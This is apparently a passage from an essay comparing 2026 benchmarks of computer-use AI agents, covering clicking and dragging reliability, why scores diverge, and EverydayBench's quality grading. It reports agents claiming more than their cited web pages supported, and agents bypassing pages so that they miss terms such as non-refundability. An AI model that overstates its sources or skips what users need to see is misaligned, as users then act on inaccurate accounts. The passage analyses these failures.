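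A shortcut can still harm the user. If an agent sends a hotel reservation directly to the site's server, it may never see the page that lists the room as non-refundable.

Steelman Labs has a stronger case on controls that demand quick reactions. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser challenges on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do far worse. *OSWorld 2.0* also says agents need to get better at handling screens that change continuously. Aggarwal and colleagues saw a mild form of the problem when they sped up the connection between GPT-6 Astra and the computer. The agent opened a "Save As" window, but the next screenshot arrived before the window had appeared. The agent had to request another screenshot, which it did 5.8 seconds later. At normal speed, the harness takes two or three seconds to return a screenshot, so the window has time to open.

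### Everyday requests with many right answers

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day's backpacking. Many bags could be right, so the researchers set criteria in advance instead of a single answer. Programs check things like arithmetic, and a language model compares the agent's claims with the web pages the agent cites. The model then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, a result needs at least 85% overall and no part below 3.

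Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 42 tasks (54.55%). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed four fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all 23 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting, agents succeeded in 32.3% of their attempts.

The test hardly measures clicking, because the agents ran in command-line programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which can fetch a page's text without interacting with the page. Claude Haiku 5.5, which lost no points to clicking errors in the office study, passed only 24.7% of these tasks.

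Huang and colleagues looked closely at four of the strongest combinations, which lost points on 57% of the parts, but usually only one point out of five. About half of the deductions were for research, most often because the agent claimed more than its source supported. For example, when a bookstore asked for ways to expand its newsletter, Opus 5.5 suggested rewarding referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit. The page it cited mentioned only the thank-you.

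More than a quarter of the deductions were for needs that the user hadn't spelled out. One user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to visitors, and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but never looked up whether local rules allow such rentals. If they don't, the rest of its market research is useless to the buyer.

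The choice of harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of the tasks with Codex and 13.0% with Qwen Code. When the researchers scored the same results again 30 days later, the average had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4% because the cited pages no longer supported some claims. A price, for example, may change before the user acts on it.

Scores on Odysseys, a 2026 test by Jang, Koh and colleagues, should depend more on how well agents operate pages. The test uses long tasks on live websites and, according to Huang and colleagues, grades the record of the agent's actions against a list of checkpoints.

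### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Best score | What counts | How far it tests clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office study, December 2026 | 98% | Average credit | Fully, except for dragging |
| Online-Mind2Web, July 2026 | 97.0% | Whole tasks | Largely, though web search can replace some of it |
| OSWorld 2.1, November 2026 | 89.3% | Average credit | Partly, if agents still bypass pages |
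| EverydayBench, November 2026 | 54.55% | Whole tasks of good quality | Hardly at all |
| OSWorld 2.0, September 2026 | 41.7% | Whole tasks | Partly, since agents can bypass pages |

Much of this comes from how each study defines success. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the credit on OSWorld 2.0 but completed only 41.7% of the tasks. If the office study had counted only perfect files, its scores would probably be only slightly lower, since Opus 5.5 got full marks on 50 of the 52 tasks.

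The age of the models affects scores on some tests. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, produced both the often-quoted 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and the best score of 47% on WebRetriever's full retrieval tasks. Age can't explain the low scores on EverydayBench, because the newer Opus 5.5 is at or near the top both there and in the office study. Results on those two differ because of the requests. An office task specifies what the finished file should contain, while the would-be cabin owner relied on the agent to think of the rental rules.

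### Which basic actions are dependable now?

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon can reliably click a visible button, cell or menu item, type text and save a file, at least in Office for the web. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly can too, since it lost only 0.1% of the credit outside the two line-following tasks. The 97.0% score on Online-Mind2Web suggests that the best agents can also search and set filters on many live sites, because wrong or missing filters were Operator's main weakness on that test.

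Even these models need to check the screen after they click. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so it misses about one target in 14 when it has a single attempt on a crowded professional screen. In a browser, it can usually see that the click failed and try again, provided the first click did no harm.

It is still unclear how reliably the newest models can drag controls such as sliders. The office study didn't test dragging, and ComponentBench, where agents struggled with it, tested only older models. The newest models may be much better. Until they are tested, it is safer to have an agent type a price into a box, if the site has one, than drag a slider. Controls that move or disappear quickly call for similar caution.

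By contrast, the ten small open models that Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested in October 2026 still failed on most drags and most selections, such as dropdown choices. Basic actions are therefore still a serious limit for developers who want a cheap agent that runs on their own computers.

Reliability depends on the type of page as well as the model. A spreadsheet in Office keeps the same layout from day to day, but a shop may cover its Buy button with an advert, demand a captcha or block the agent's login, as many sites did in Web Bench. An agent that is denied access can't place an order, however accurately it clicks.
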